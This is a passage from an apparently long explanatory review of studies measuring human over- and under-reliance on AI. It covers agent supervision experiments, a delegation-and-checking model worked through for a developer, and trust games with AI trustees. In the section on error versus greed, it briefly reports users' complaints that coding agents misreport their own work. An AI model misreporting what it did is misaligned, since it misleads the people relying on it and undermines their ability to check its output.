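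Keeping a confirmed answer was also a reasonable policy. The published counts imply that in at least 183 decisions, the team's first answer was right and only one of the two AIs agreed with it. So when the AIs split and one backed the team, the team was right about six times as often as the dissenting AI. By the outcome standard the 20 cases are under-reliance, but by the policy standard most of them look like bad luck, unless something in the dissenting AI's explanation should have changed the team's mind.

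The confidence scores would not have helped much. When the AIs disagreed with each other or with the team, choosing an answer by its stated confidence was right about half the time, though teams did this in only about a dozen cases. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped more, making teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

All these rates come from volunteers who enjoy trivia and are good at it. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of both people and AIs, and each session lasted about two hours. The agents ran on models from before mid-2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same percentages may not hold for developers using current coding agents. The scoring method could carry over, but only where someone can work out what the agent would have done if the person had chosen differently, which is easy for a quiz question but hard for a week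 of changes to a shop's website.

### Stepping in while an agent plans and acts

Researchers can also get the counterfactual by randomly assigning people different amounts of control and comparing the groups. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did this with an agent that first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out through simulated services. The 248 participants each supervised six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. One group could edit the plan. A second had to approve each action before the agent took it, and could give feedback or specify a different action. A third group had both kinds of control, and a fourth had neither.

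Three of the six plans were correct and three had flaws. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the right result.

| Task | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm setting (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip planning (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

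Giving people control over the agent made no reliable difference on average, because the effects varied so much by task. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them unless someone split the step, which people who could edit the plan sometimes did. The alarm plan was already right, and people who edited it tended to make it worse. In trip planning, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who reviewed its actions could catch this.

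Control didn't improve people's judgement of the plans either. In the study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result, and their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have scored 0.50, and most people came close to doing that. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, between 3% and 21% of people distrusted each flawed plan. The researchers suspect that the plans were too plausible, since they were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. Trust in the results of the agent's actions was somewhat better calibrated, at about 0.65, but again didn't differ between the groups. Supervising the agent also took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plans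 and results.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that failed about a third of the time even with a correct plan, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding that people damaged correct plans by editing them may stay relevant for longer, because as agents improve, more of their plans will be correct, and people with the same editing habits will have more chances to spoil one.

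The experiment measures the value of control, but not whether people know when to use it, because He and colleagues decided which participants had control. Another experiment could measure both by letting people choose how much to delegate and then overruling some of their choices at random.

### Handing over real tasks to newer agents

Studies of more recent agents still rely heavily on ratings. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. On a five-point scale, they trusted the agent least with the email task, averaging 3.10, and most wanted it to ask before acting on that task, averaging 4.65. They did not react the same way to having it check the files for a graded assignment, although the stakes were higher. The researchers suggest that people trust an agent less when its action is both irreversible and visible to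 others. This is plausible, but only one of the five tasks involved sending anything, so the students may have been reacting specifically to emailing a professor.

The researchers call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, meaning dissatisfaction with an agent that did more than the user would have authorised, even when the output was good. A score based only on the quality of the email would not capture this regret. But the students had to use the agent for every task, so although their ratings measure how they felt about delegating, they don't show what the students would have chosen to delegate.

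Asking people what they would delegate doesn't settle this either. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes intended from enacted delegation and discusses an earlier study that measured only intentions. Participants said how they would delegate a task but never handed it over, so their choices had no effect on the work and there was no gain or loss to score. The paper proposes a follow-up that would record how users check the AI's contribution and whether they notice a problem, interrupt the AI and take back control.

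## How much checking would be right?

A record of how users check an agent's work doesn't show whether they checked enough. Leaving output unchecked is over-reliance only if checking would have been worth the effort, so a benchmark has to weigh that effort against the errors it would prevent. The scores in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, as worked through earlier, count right answers but not the effort needed to get them.

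*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which a user who follows the best policy still appears to over-rely. The AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and the best policy is to accept its answers unchecked. If accepting a wrong answer counts as 1 and a partly right one as 0.5, this user scores 0.15 for over-reliance. Biswas therefore prefers to measure *regret*, the expected payoff of the best action minus that of the action taken, which is zero for this user.

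Earlier researchers had weighed effort in a similar way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of doing or checking a task against the benefit. This could explain why AI explanations had often failed to reduce over-reliance, as they hadn't made checking any easier. In aviation research, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scores how operators divide their attention in a flight simulation, so that researchers can compare their monitoring with the best schedule.

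### A model of delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who chooses *d*, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort (from 0 to 1) she puts into checking its output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

Let p_w be the worker's chance of getting the task right alone and p_a the AI's. The detection function φ(s) is the chance that she catches an error when she checks with effort s. It starts at zero, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. The chance that the task ends up right is

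success = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

The three terms cover work she does herself, delegated work that the AI gets right, and AI errors that she catches and then repairs correctly. Her expected cost is

cost = (1 − d)·C_w + d·[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w]

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The last term is the cost of redoing work after she finds an error.

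The worker and the institution that employs her put different values on the same result:

worker's utility = b_W·success − ℓ_W·(1 − success) − cost

institution's utility = b_I·success − ℓ_I·(1 − success) − ξ·cost

Here b is the benefit of a right result, ℓ is the loss from a wrong one, and ξ is the share of the worker's cost that the institution bears. The worker chooses d and s to maximise her own utility, and the institution's payoff depends on that choice.

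### Two developers with the same agent

Suppose the worker is the shop's developer and the task is to repair the website. With Huang and colleagues' default values, she gets 75% of repairs right on her own and the agent gets 65%. She gains 8 from a right repair and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the shop gains 14 or loses 12. The shop bears 0.3 of her cost, the agent is free to run, and checking with effort s costs s. We also assume that a repair by hand costs her 2.5. The units are arbitrary, and the researchers chose the values to make the model's effects visible, so the results are not estimates for any real workplace.

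If she does the repair by hand, the two utilities are

developer: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0

shop: 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75

If she delegates it and doesn't check, they are

developer: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1

shop: 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how good she is at it. The default detection function is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is her checking ability. Catching an error gives her a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 = 10.5 to her, but redoing the work costs 2.5. A caught error is therefore worth 8. The agent makes an error 35% of the time, so the net value of checking is

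0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s = 2.8·φ(s) − s

At zero effort, 2.8·φ(s) rises at a rate of 5.6α per unit of effort, and each unit costs 1. With α = 0.1 the return is only 0.56 and falls from there, so her best effort is zero. With α = 1 the first bit of effort returns 5.6 times its cost, and she should continue until the return has dropped to 1:

5.6 ÷ (1 + 2s)² = 1, so s = (√5.6 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.68

At that effort she catches 58% of the agent's errors. The probability of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.577 × 0.75 = 0.80, and her cost is 0.68 for checking plus 0.51 for redoing work.

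| | By hand | Delegated, weak checker (α = 0.1) | Delegated, strong checker (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checking effort for her | – | 0 | 0.68 |
| Chance of a right result | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Her cost | 2.5 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Her utility | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.03 |
| The shop's utility | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.48 |

When the strong checker delegates, both the checker and the shop gain. When the weak checker delegates, she gains 1.1 and the shop loses 1.85. She loses 1.4 from the lower success rate but gains 2.5 from the saved effort, while the shop loses 2.6 and gains only 0.75. Huang and colleagues call this *rational over-delegation*, because she knows exactly how good the agent is and has made no mistake by her own standard.

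Even at full effort, the weak checker would catch only one error in six. The shop's utility would then be 5.69, less than the 6.75 it gets when she works by hand, so the shop would prefer that she not delegate at all. It would prefer full effort from the strong checker, which would raise success to 0.825 and the shop's utility to 8.98. The right amount of checking for the strong checker is therefore 0.68 by her own utility and 1 by the shop's, and a researcher who wants to call 0.68 too little has to say whose utility they are using.

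The conflict over delegation arises only if the agent is less accurate than the worker. If the agent is at least as accurate, the shop also gains from delegation, but it would still want her to check more than she would choose to.

### Why behaviour can change abruptly

For any given checking effort, the worker's utility is linear in d. If delegating one repair raises her utility, delegating every similar repair does too, so she delegates either all of them or none. With weak checking ability and the default values, unchecked delegation gives her more utility than manual work once the cost of a manual repair exceeds 1.4. A developer whose cost rises from 1.39 to 1.41 therefore switches from doing every repair herself to delegating every repair and checking none, which lowers the success rate from 75% to 65% and the shop's utility from 7.08 to 4.9.

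The switch from manual work to checked delegation is also abrupt. When a repair by hand costs 1, the developer works by hand until her checking ability reaches about 0.35, then delegates everything and checks with an effort of about 0.75. The shop's utility falls from 7.2 to 7.0 at that point, even though she has become better at checking.

Huang and colleagues describe sharp transitions among all three ways of working, but with their default detection function the move from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual. In the worked example, effort rises smoothly from zero once checking ability passes 0.18. The shop remains worse off than with manual work until ability reaches about 0.37, even though she is already checking. Huang and colleagues also show that effort jumps if the detection function starts flat, meaning that the first bit of checking is nearly useless, as could happen when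 she has to understand a whole file before she can find any fault in it.

A survey of many workers might show no jump, because people reach their thresholds at different points. Huang and colleagues get smoother boundaries when they average over tasks of different difficulty. If they add a small penalty that grows with the square of the share delegated, a weak checker whose manual cost is 1.5 delegates half her work instead of all.

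Biswas found that variation among users also smooths out a different kind of jump, in which people stop checking because they see others not checking. In a simplified model with identical users, checking can drop suddenly. In simulations with 400 varied users, the share of decisions that included checking fell from 29% to 0.2% as peer influence grew, but without a sudden drop. Average checking can therefore decline gradually even when individuals change abruptly, and only records of the same person over time could show those abrupt changes.

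### A better agent and a worse result

Because the choice is all-or-nothing, a better agent can also leave the institution worse off. Suppose the weak checker again has a manual cost of 1. When the agent is right 65% of the time, she does the repairs by hand, and the shop gets 7.2. If the agent improves to 70%, she gets 3.8 from delegating and 3.5 from doing the repairs by hand, so she delegates everything and checks nothing. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the shop gets 6.2.

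The shop loses when the agent's accuracy is between about 68%, where she switches, and about 74%. Above 74%, the agent is nearly as accurate as she is, and the saving in effort makes up for the remaining difference. If she had already been delegating everything unchecked, the shop would gain from any improvement in the agent. A study that measured only the average effect of a new agent could miss both the losses among workers who had just switched and the gains among the others, because they would partly cancel out.

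### Three reasons for the same unchecked error

An agent's error can get through because the person has a mistaken belief about the agent, has little personally at stake, or is bad at checking. The strong checker from the worked example would stop checking in any of these cases. With the default detection function, the return on her first unit of checking is

2α × the error rate she expects × (her stakes × p_w − C_w)

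where her stakes are b_W + ℓ_W, the difference to her between a right and a wrong result. A unit of checking costs 1, so she checks only if this return is above 1.

| Situation | What is different | Return on the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | – | 2 × 1 × 0.35 × 8 = 5.6 |
| Poor checking ability | α is 0.1 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 8 = 0.56 |
| Low personal stakes | A right result is worth 4 to her, a wrong one costs 1 | 2 × 1 × 0.35 × 1.25 = 0.88 |
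| Mistaken belief | She thinks the agent is right 95% of the time | 2 × 1 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.8 |

In the last three situations she delegates, checks nothing and lets through errors in 35% of repairs, and the shop gets 4.9 each time. But only the mistaken belief makes her worse off by her own standard. She gets 3.1 when checking would have given her 4.03, a regret of 0.93. In the other two cases her regret is zero, and telling her the agent's true accuracy would change nothing. A test suite that makes faults easier to find would help when she is poor at checking, and a bonus for correct repairs might help when her stakes are low.

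Smaller mistakes about the agent's accuracy also matter. Huang and colleagues extend the model to a worker who thinks the agent is right 70% or 60% of the time when it is actually right 65% of the time. When they believe 70%, the strong checker only cuts her effort from 0.68 to 0.60, but the weak checker with a manual cost of 1 switches from manual work to unchecked delegation, which leaves her 0.4 worse off and the shop 2.3 worse off. Underestimating the agent keeps more people working by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but also some useful delegation.

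### Telling the reasons apart

The return on checking is a product of ability, expected error rate and stakes, so researchers need to measure each separately to tell which was low when someone checked little. To measure the expected error rate, they can ask people before each task how likely the agent is to be right, and compare the answers with the agent's record on similar tasks. To measure ability, they can give people outputs with known errors and a fixed amount of time to check them, which separates skill from willingness. They can test the role of stakes by randomly varying what people earn for a correct result. They also need to record time limits, because a worker who has no time to do the task or check the agent's work properly may behave like someone who doesn't care.

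The data that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate their model contain only some of this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment they come from, in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Huang and colleagues use one clinician and 38 cases, and count a case as right only if all 14 diagnoses match the experts' labels. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right alone and 39.5% with the AI, and the AI alone got 36.8% right. From these three figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors.

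That estimate rests on a difference of one case out of 38 (15 cases, or 39.5%, versus 14, or 36.8%). The researchers had also removed the cases in which a clinician overrode a correct AI output, 4.9% of the total, because the model cannot represent such mistakes. If this clinician's share was typical, about two cases are missing, enough to erase the one-case advantage. Removing these cases also removed direct evidence of under-reliance.

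The time figures are also doubtful. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI slowed radiologists by 4% on average. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the time to entering results and subtract an estimate of that part. After this adjustment, the clinician appears faster with the AI, at 117 seconds compared with 173 without it. They also treat every reading with the AI as fully delegated, although the radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's predictions together and made the diagnosis themselves, which is closer to taking advice than to delegating.

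Huang and colleagues infer the clinician's stakes from behaviour. They assume that the clinician knew the AI's true error rate and checked exactly as much as was worthwhile, then calculate what the stakes must have been. They get 4,646 seconds, as if a right diagnosis were worth 77 minutes of the clinician's time. If the clinician had believed the AI made half as many errors as it did, the same behaviour would imply stakes nearly twice as high. The method therefore can't distinguish a mistaken belief about the error rate from a difference in stakes. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration, and 38 cases can't support much more than that.

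The original experiment has better evidence on beliefs. Radiologists gave a probability for each diagnosis with and without the AI's prediction, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how they combined that prediction with their own judgment. In the best-fitting model, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. This makes it hard to defend the assumption that these radiologists had accurate beliefs about the AI's error rate, although it doesn't measure those beliefs directly.

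### When the assumptions fail

The model also assumes that a worker who finds an error is as likely to get that task right as any other, but the radiology data suggest otherwise. Even among cases with the same correct diagnosis, radiologists working without the AI tended to give higher probabilities when the AI's prediction was higher. Both read the same image, so an X-ray that misled one could easily mislead the other. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists, like the model, treated their own judgement and the AI's prediction as independent.

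This assumption has a large effect on the worked example. Suppose the strong checker still gets 75% of all repairs right alone, but only 50% of those the agent gets wrong, perhaps because a confusing bug report misleads them both. Catching an error is now worth less, so her best level of effort falls from 0.68 to 0.39. She gets 73% of repairs right with the agent, compared with 75% by hand. She still gains by delegating, but the shop loses 0.09 instead of gaining 1.73.

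The assumption that users know an agent's error rate is also strong, particularly when they have just started using the agent. In Biswas's model, users find out whether the AI's answer is correct only by checking it. Accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker, overly favourable signal. What they learn by checking on one task also helps them decide how much to check on the next.

Huang and colleagues leave out that benefit because their worker performs only one task and can't use what she learned on a later one. Their benchmark could therefore count a new user's careful checking as wasted effort even if it were a sensible way to find out what the agent can do. Trust games with repeated rounds and paid checking address this problem directly. The single task also leaves out changes in skill. A developer who delegates all repairs for a year may become slower at doing them by hand and worse at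 spotting faults, and both changes would alter how much checking is right for her.

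## What does a trust game measure when the partner is an AI?

Economists measure trust with a two-player game. One player, the trustor, can send money to the other, the trustee, who decides how much to give back. Unlike a questionnaire, the game shows what people do when their own money is at risk. Several groups of researchers have now had an AI play the trustee.

### Ten dollars, tripled

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the standard trust game in 1995. The trustor gets $10 and decides how much of it to send to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, so if the trustor sends $5, she keeps $5 and the trustee receives $15. The trustee can return any part of the $15, or nothing. The players are usually anonymous and meet only once, so the trustee has no reputation to protect.

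If the trustor sends *s* dollars and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled amount, she ends with

10 − s + 3rs = 10 + (3r − 1)s

The trustor therefore profits from sending money when the trustee returns more than a third of what they receive. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and a trustor who expects this sends nothing, although sending everything would have given the pair $20 more in total.

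Most people are more trusting and more trustworthy than that. In Johnson and Mislin's 2011 meta-analysis, trustors sent half their money on average, and trustees returned 37% of what they received. At that rate, a trustor who sent $5 could expect about $5.58 back, a small profit.

Strictly, trust is an attitude and the transfer is an act, though economists often call the transfer "trust". The transfer resembles delegation, because the trustor commits herself before she knows what the trustee will do. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) uses four conditions from the sociologist James Coleman to explain why the act is good evidence of the attitude: the trustor acts voluntarily, the trustee responds later, the trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the trustor has shown it, and abuse leaves the trustor worse off than if she had sent nothing.

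The amount sent doesn't by itself show whether the sender trusted too much or too little. Researchers also need to know how the trustee behaves. Judged by expected earnings, the sender trusts too much if she sends money to someone likely to return less than a third of the tripled amount, and too little if she holds back from someone likely to return more.

### When the trustee is a machine

Experimenters who put an AI in the trustee's place have to decide who receives the money it keeps. Unlike a person, a language model that returns $5 out of $15 gives up nothing it could have spent. If nobody receives the AI's share, a generous trustor also has less reason to send money. Some experimenters avoid this problem by paying the AI's earnings to a real person.

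Researchers also have to consider whether players think the machine can betray them, because people may mind being cheated more than being unlucky. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which people trusted a human trustee in 49% of rounds and a computer that decided at random in 63%. A person received the trustee's earnings in both cases. The difference came mainly from men.

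People may be less forgiving of a language model than of a random computer. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. 83% of participants said they condemned betrayal by a language-model agent more strongly than betrayal by a rule-based program. One suggested reason is that the model's natural language makes it seem more human.

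The result also depends on what players know about the machine. Even between people, trustors trust more if the instructions call the other player a "partner" instead of an "opponent". With an AI, the prompt it received may matter more than the label. In *Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?*, Livingston, Rankich and Shen (2024) registered a plan for 360 people to play three games each with ChatGPT. The researchers prompt it to play as a rational, self-interested person would, prompt it to play as someone who believes in fairness and reciprocity, or use a prompt with no guidance on how to decide. A player who sends money to ChatGPT without knowing the prompt is partly guessing what the experimenter told it to do.

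### When ChatGPT decides for another person

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, in which ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real people, who kept the earnings. There were 2,905 players, and another 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In the trust game, one of five games, each player started with 5 units of money, and the trustor could send either 2 or nothing. If the trustor sent 2, the trustee received 6 and could return any whole number of them.

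In four of the six versions of the experiment, players made separate decisions for a partner who would decide personally and for one whose decisions ChatGPT would make. They sent the money 74% of the time when a person would decide what to return, and 62% of the time when ChatGPT would. Trustees also returned less to a person when ChatGPT had made that person's decision to trust them. They returned 2.35 units compared with 2.55, a small difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation.

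The drop of 12 percentage points in trust may have been sensible rather than a sign of under-reliance. ChatGPT often trusted others but was not very trustworthy itself, and trustors' expected earnings fell when it was randomly assigned to make the trustee's decision. Players got no feedback between games, so they couldn't have learned this during the experiment, but they did rate the AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). Asking the same people for both decisions may also have exaggerated the drop in trust by inviting them to treat the two cases differently.

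Players nevertheless let ChatGPT decide for them whether to trust the other player 51% of the time when that player would know about it, and 55% of the time when the player wouldn't. Someone can think ChatGPT will make a reasonable choice on her behalf and still doubt that it will return her money when it plays for somebody else. Delegating also saved work, because players who decided for themselves had to write a justification. The 51% may therefore partly reflect a wish to avoid that work, and not only trust in ChatGPT.

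When players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. They trusted less only when they knew ChatGPT was involved.

People don't necessarily entrust more money to a more humanlike AI. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics, then decide how many of 100 points to entrust to it in a paid trust game. The chatbot had either a human name and a warm, informal manner, or a robot emoji and a style that kept to the facts. People found the warmer version more humanlike and exchanged more messages with it, but the average amount they sent was practically the same (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). Further tests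 ruled out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

The humanlike design didn't change how people rated the chatbot's competence and intelligence, which may explain why they didn't trust it with more money. A friendly chat about food also gives people little evidence of how a chatbot will divide points.

### Choosing between a person and a bot

Researchers can find out whether players trust an AI too much or too little by comparing what players expect to get back with what the AI returns. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that did this with 675 people. In each round, a trustor with 10 points could keep them or give them all to one of two candidates, who would receive 30. Before choosing, the trustor could ask each candidate a question. The candidates replied, then decided how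 much they would return if chosen. Players met in new combinations every round, so they could learn about types of candidate but not build a relationship with one.

Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, though nobody told the players this in the first experiment. The bots would return 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups, a difference of 2.57 standard deviations. Both averages were above the 10 points players needed to break even, but bots were a much better choice. Players could in principle have recognised the bots by their longer messages, which averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people's.

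The trustors still chose people about as often as bots. They expected a bot to return 13.7 points, which was 5.4 too few. Their expectations of people were roughly right at first, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from human candidates who would return only 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that trustors had noticed the bots' generosity but attributed it to people as well. The same players therefore trusted bots too little and people too much. The investment rate alone would not have shown this. Trustors invested in 86% of rounds, compared with 93% in groups without bots, and the difference was not statistically significant.

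In the second experiment, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, and in half the groups a label showed which ones were. With labels, trustors who invested chose people 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five. By the final round they expected 18.2 points from a bot, which was still 1.8 points too low. They earned 2.7 points less than the best choice would have earned them, compared with 3.9 points less in groups without labels.

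The shift from people to bots is tentative, since each condition had only 15 groups and both preferences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.038). Still, it suggests that results from one-shot games can be misleading about the effects of disclosure. A label may put people off at first but then help them learn which partners are reliable. The players in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues had no chance to learn this.

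### What repeated rounds add

When the same two players play repeatedly, researchers can also measure how quickly trust rises after a good return and falls after a bad one. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled as human and some as AI. A program controlled all six, and each repaid with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, which players had to learn through play.

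At the start, players invested equally often in both kinds of trustee. Over the rounds, they came to invest more often in the AI trustees because they were less likely to stop investing in them after a loss. After a successful investment, players' behaviour towards the two kinds didn't differ.

Tan and colleagues analysed these choices with a reinforcement learning model, which treats a player as someone who keeps a running estimate of how well investing will turn out and corrects it after each round. In its simplest form, the correction is

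new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the trustee repays and 0 if not. The learning rate can differ between good and bad outcomes. Suppose that two players both start with an estimate of 0.5, and that one has a learning rate of 0.4 for losses and the other 0.2. After three losses in a row, their estimates are 0.11 and 0.26. If the trustee then repays, and both learn from gains at a rate of 0.3, the estimates recover to 0.38 and 0.48. (These numbers are invented.)

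In the best-fitting model, players learned more slowly from losses when the trustee was an AI, but they learned from gains at the same rate and started with the same estimate. Their choices also followed their estimates less closely, which Tan and colleagues interpret as more exploration.

Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient than trust in humans. Resilient trust helps a player when a good partner has an occasional bad round, but loses the player points when the partner is unreliable. If a trustee who repays sends back half of the tripled amount, a player who invests 10 points gets back an average of 3.75 from the least reliable trustee, 7.5 from the middle one and 11.25 from the most reliable, so only the last is worth investing in. Tan and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to the changes in investment over the rounds. It predicted that players would settle on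 a higher level of investment in AI trustees than in human ones, whatever the odds of repayment. Under the assumed payoffs, that would be over-reliance on the two less reliable AI trustees.

Choices were noisier with AI trustees, and this noise, rather than tolerance, may also explain some of the extra investment. A player who chooses more or less at random will keep investing in a bad trustee about half the time, even if she has learned that it is bad.

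### Language models as players

Researchers also have language models play trust games without a human partner, either to study the models or in the hope of using them as cheap substitutes for human subjects.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 models for a *trustworthiness prior*, a default estimate of how much a trustee returns. They showed a model five past rounds and asked what share the trustee would return in a new one. They used the answer to simulate five more rounds, showed the model those, and repeated the process 30 times. Because the model saw only five rounds at a time, the influence of the starting examples faded and its answers settled around its default. GPT-4.1's default came closest to how people behave as trustees. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast gave lower estimates than the human average.

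This probably does not measure how trustworthy a model is, because the model is prompted to imagine being a researcher and predict what somebody else will do. Yan and colleagues checked the estimates against GPT-4.1's own behaviour as a trustee. Predictions based on its default and predictions based on human data both correlated with its actual returns at 0.82, and predictions that started from no particular expectation correlated at 0.79. The check therefore provides little evidence that the method has captured something specific to the model.

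The evidence for using models as substitutes for people is mixed as well. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models invented personas and had them play as trustors. In an experiment by Cox that they used for comparison, people sent $6.0 on average in a normal trust game but only $3.6 when the trustee couldn't return anything. GPT-4 sent $6.9 in the normal game and $6.3 when nothing could be returned. Xie and colleagues count this as human-like because GPT-4, like people, sent more when it could get something back. But the possibility of a return added $2.4 to what people sent and only $0.6 to what GPT-4 sent, so most of what looked like trust in GPT-4 was closer to generosity.

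A model can send less money while predicting a higher return. In *Social Priors* (2026), the language model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training, but it predicted a slightly higher return after the antisocial training ($13.2 compared with $12.6).

Substituting AI models for human players looks weakest in repeated games. Hang, Ling and Liu compared 100 people with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 over 50 rounds. People adjusted to how trustworthy their partner was, and reacted about as strongly to unexpected gains as to violations. The models mostly kept to a fixed pattern regardless of earlier rounds, so researchers can't use them to learn how quickly human trust recovers after a loss.

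The trust game reduces trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs, as *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* points out. Researchers would therefore learn little about how a model handles real work, even if it played exactly like a person. For example, a model that returns half the money in the game may still write a faulty refund page.

### Generosity, risk and error

The amount sent reflects generosity and willingness to take risks as well as trust. Players in Cox's experiment sent $3.6 even when they could get nothing back, which suggests that more than half of an average transfer may be generosity. In another experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, only 36% of the 159 people who sent money expected to get back more than they had sent.

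Researchers can correct for generosity by having the same person play with and without the possibility of a return, and using the difference as the measure of trust. When Chaudhuri and Gangadharan did this, players sent $4.33 when a return was possible and $1.35 when it wasn't, and those who expected more back showed a larger difference. Dvorak and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Their players also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT decided for the other person, so part of the 12-point drop may reflect lower generosity.

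Comparing a trust game with a gamble at the same odds can separate trust from willingness to take risks. In *Brain substrates explain differences in the adoption and degree of financial digitalization*, people played both a trust game and a game in which a computer returned points with the same probabilities as the human trustees. Any difference in what they send must come from how they feel about the partner. Earlier experiments found differences in opposite directions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people wanted better odds before trusting a person than before taking an equivalent gamble. Fetchenhauer and Dunning told players that 46% of trustees would repay them, and 54% of players trusted, while only 29% accepted a gamble with the same odds. An experimenter who finds that people treat an AI differently from a person should therefore include the gamble too, to see which partner they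 treat differently from a gamble.

Another fair objection is that AI agents fail mostly through error, while a trustee in the game fails to repay out of greed. A coding agent gains nothing by breaking a refund page, so the developer using it worries mainly about its ability, whereas any trustee in the classic game is able to return the money. Yan and colleagues answer that delegating to an AI still means accepting a possible loss based on a belief about what it will do, whether the loss comes from a failure, an invented fact or misleading advice. Only the odds and size of the loss matter for the trustor's earnings. The distinction between error and greed is also less sharp when agents misreport their own work, because this feels more like betrayal than a mistake. Mittal and colleagues found this complaint among users.

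Experimenters can also build error into the game. *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* uses Charness and Dufwenberg's version, with a person, a computer or a robot as trustee. If the trustor opts out, each player gets €5. If she opts in, the trustee can keep €14 and leave her nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gives her €12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. A trustor who gets nothing can't tell whether the trustee kept the €14 or rolled the die and she was unlucky. If she was 90% sure beforehand that the trustee would roll, she should still think it 60% likely that the trustee did. A developer faces the same uncertainty when an agent's repair fails, since the agent may be unreliable or the bug may have been unusually hard.

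Even in this version, the trustor sees at once how much money she has. A developer may not find out for weeks that the refund code is wrong, or may never find out if no customer complains. So people probably learn about a partner faster in a trust game than they would about a coding agent at work.

The classic game also gives the trustor no chance to check what the trustee has done. This is deliberate, because someone who can inspect the result before committing isn't relying on trust alone. But a developer who distrusts an agent may still delegate a lot of work to it because she intends to read every change, whereas in the classic game the same distrust would lead her to send little or nothing. Newer versions let the trustor pay to check.

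## What changes when the trusting player can pay to check?

In each round, a player who can pay to find out what her partner did decides whether to rely on the partner and whether to check. The classic trust game includes only the first decision, so the amount she sends has to be the measure of trust. Some researchers in evolutionary game theory propose using the second decision instead. They say a player trusts her partner if she checks less often once the partner has behaved well.

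### Trust as a fall in checking

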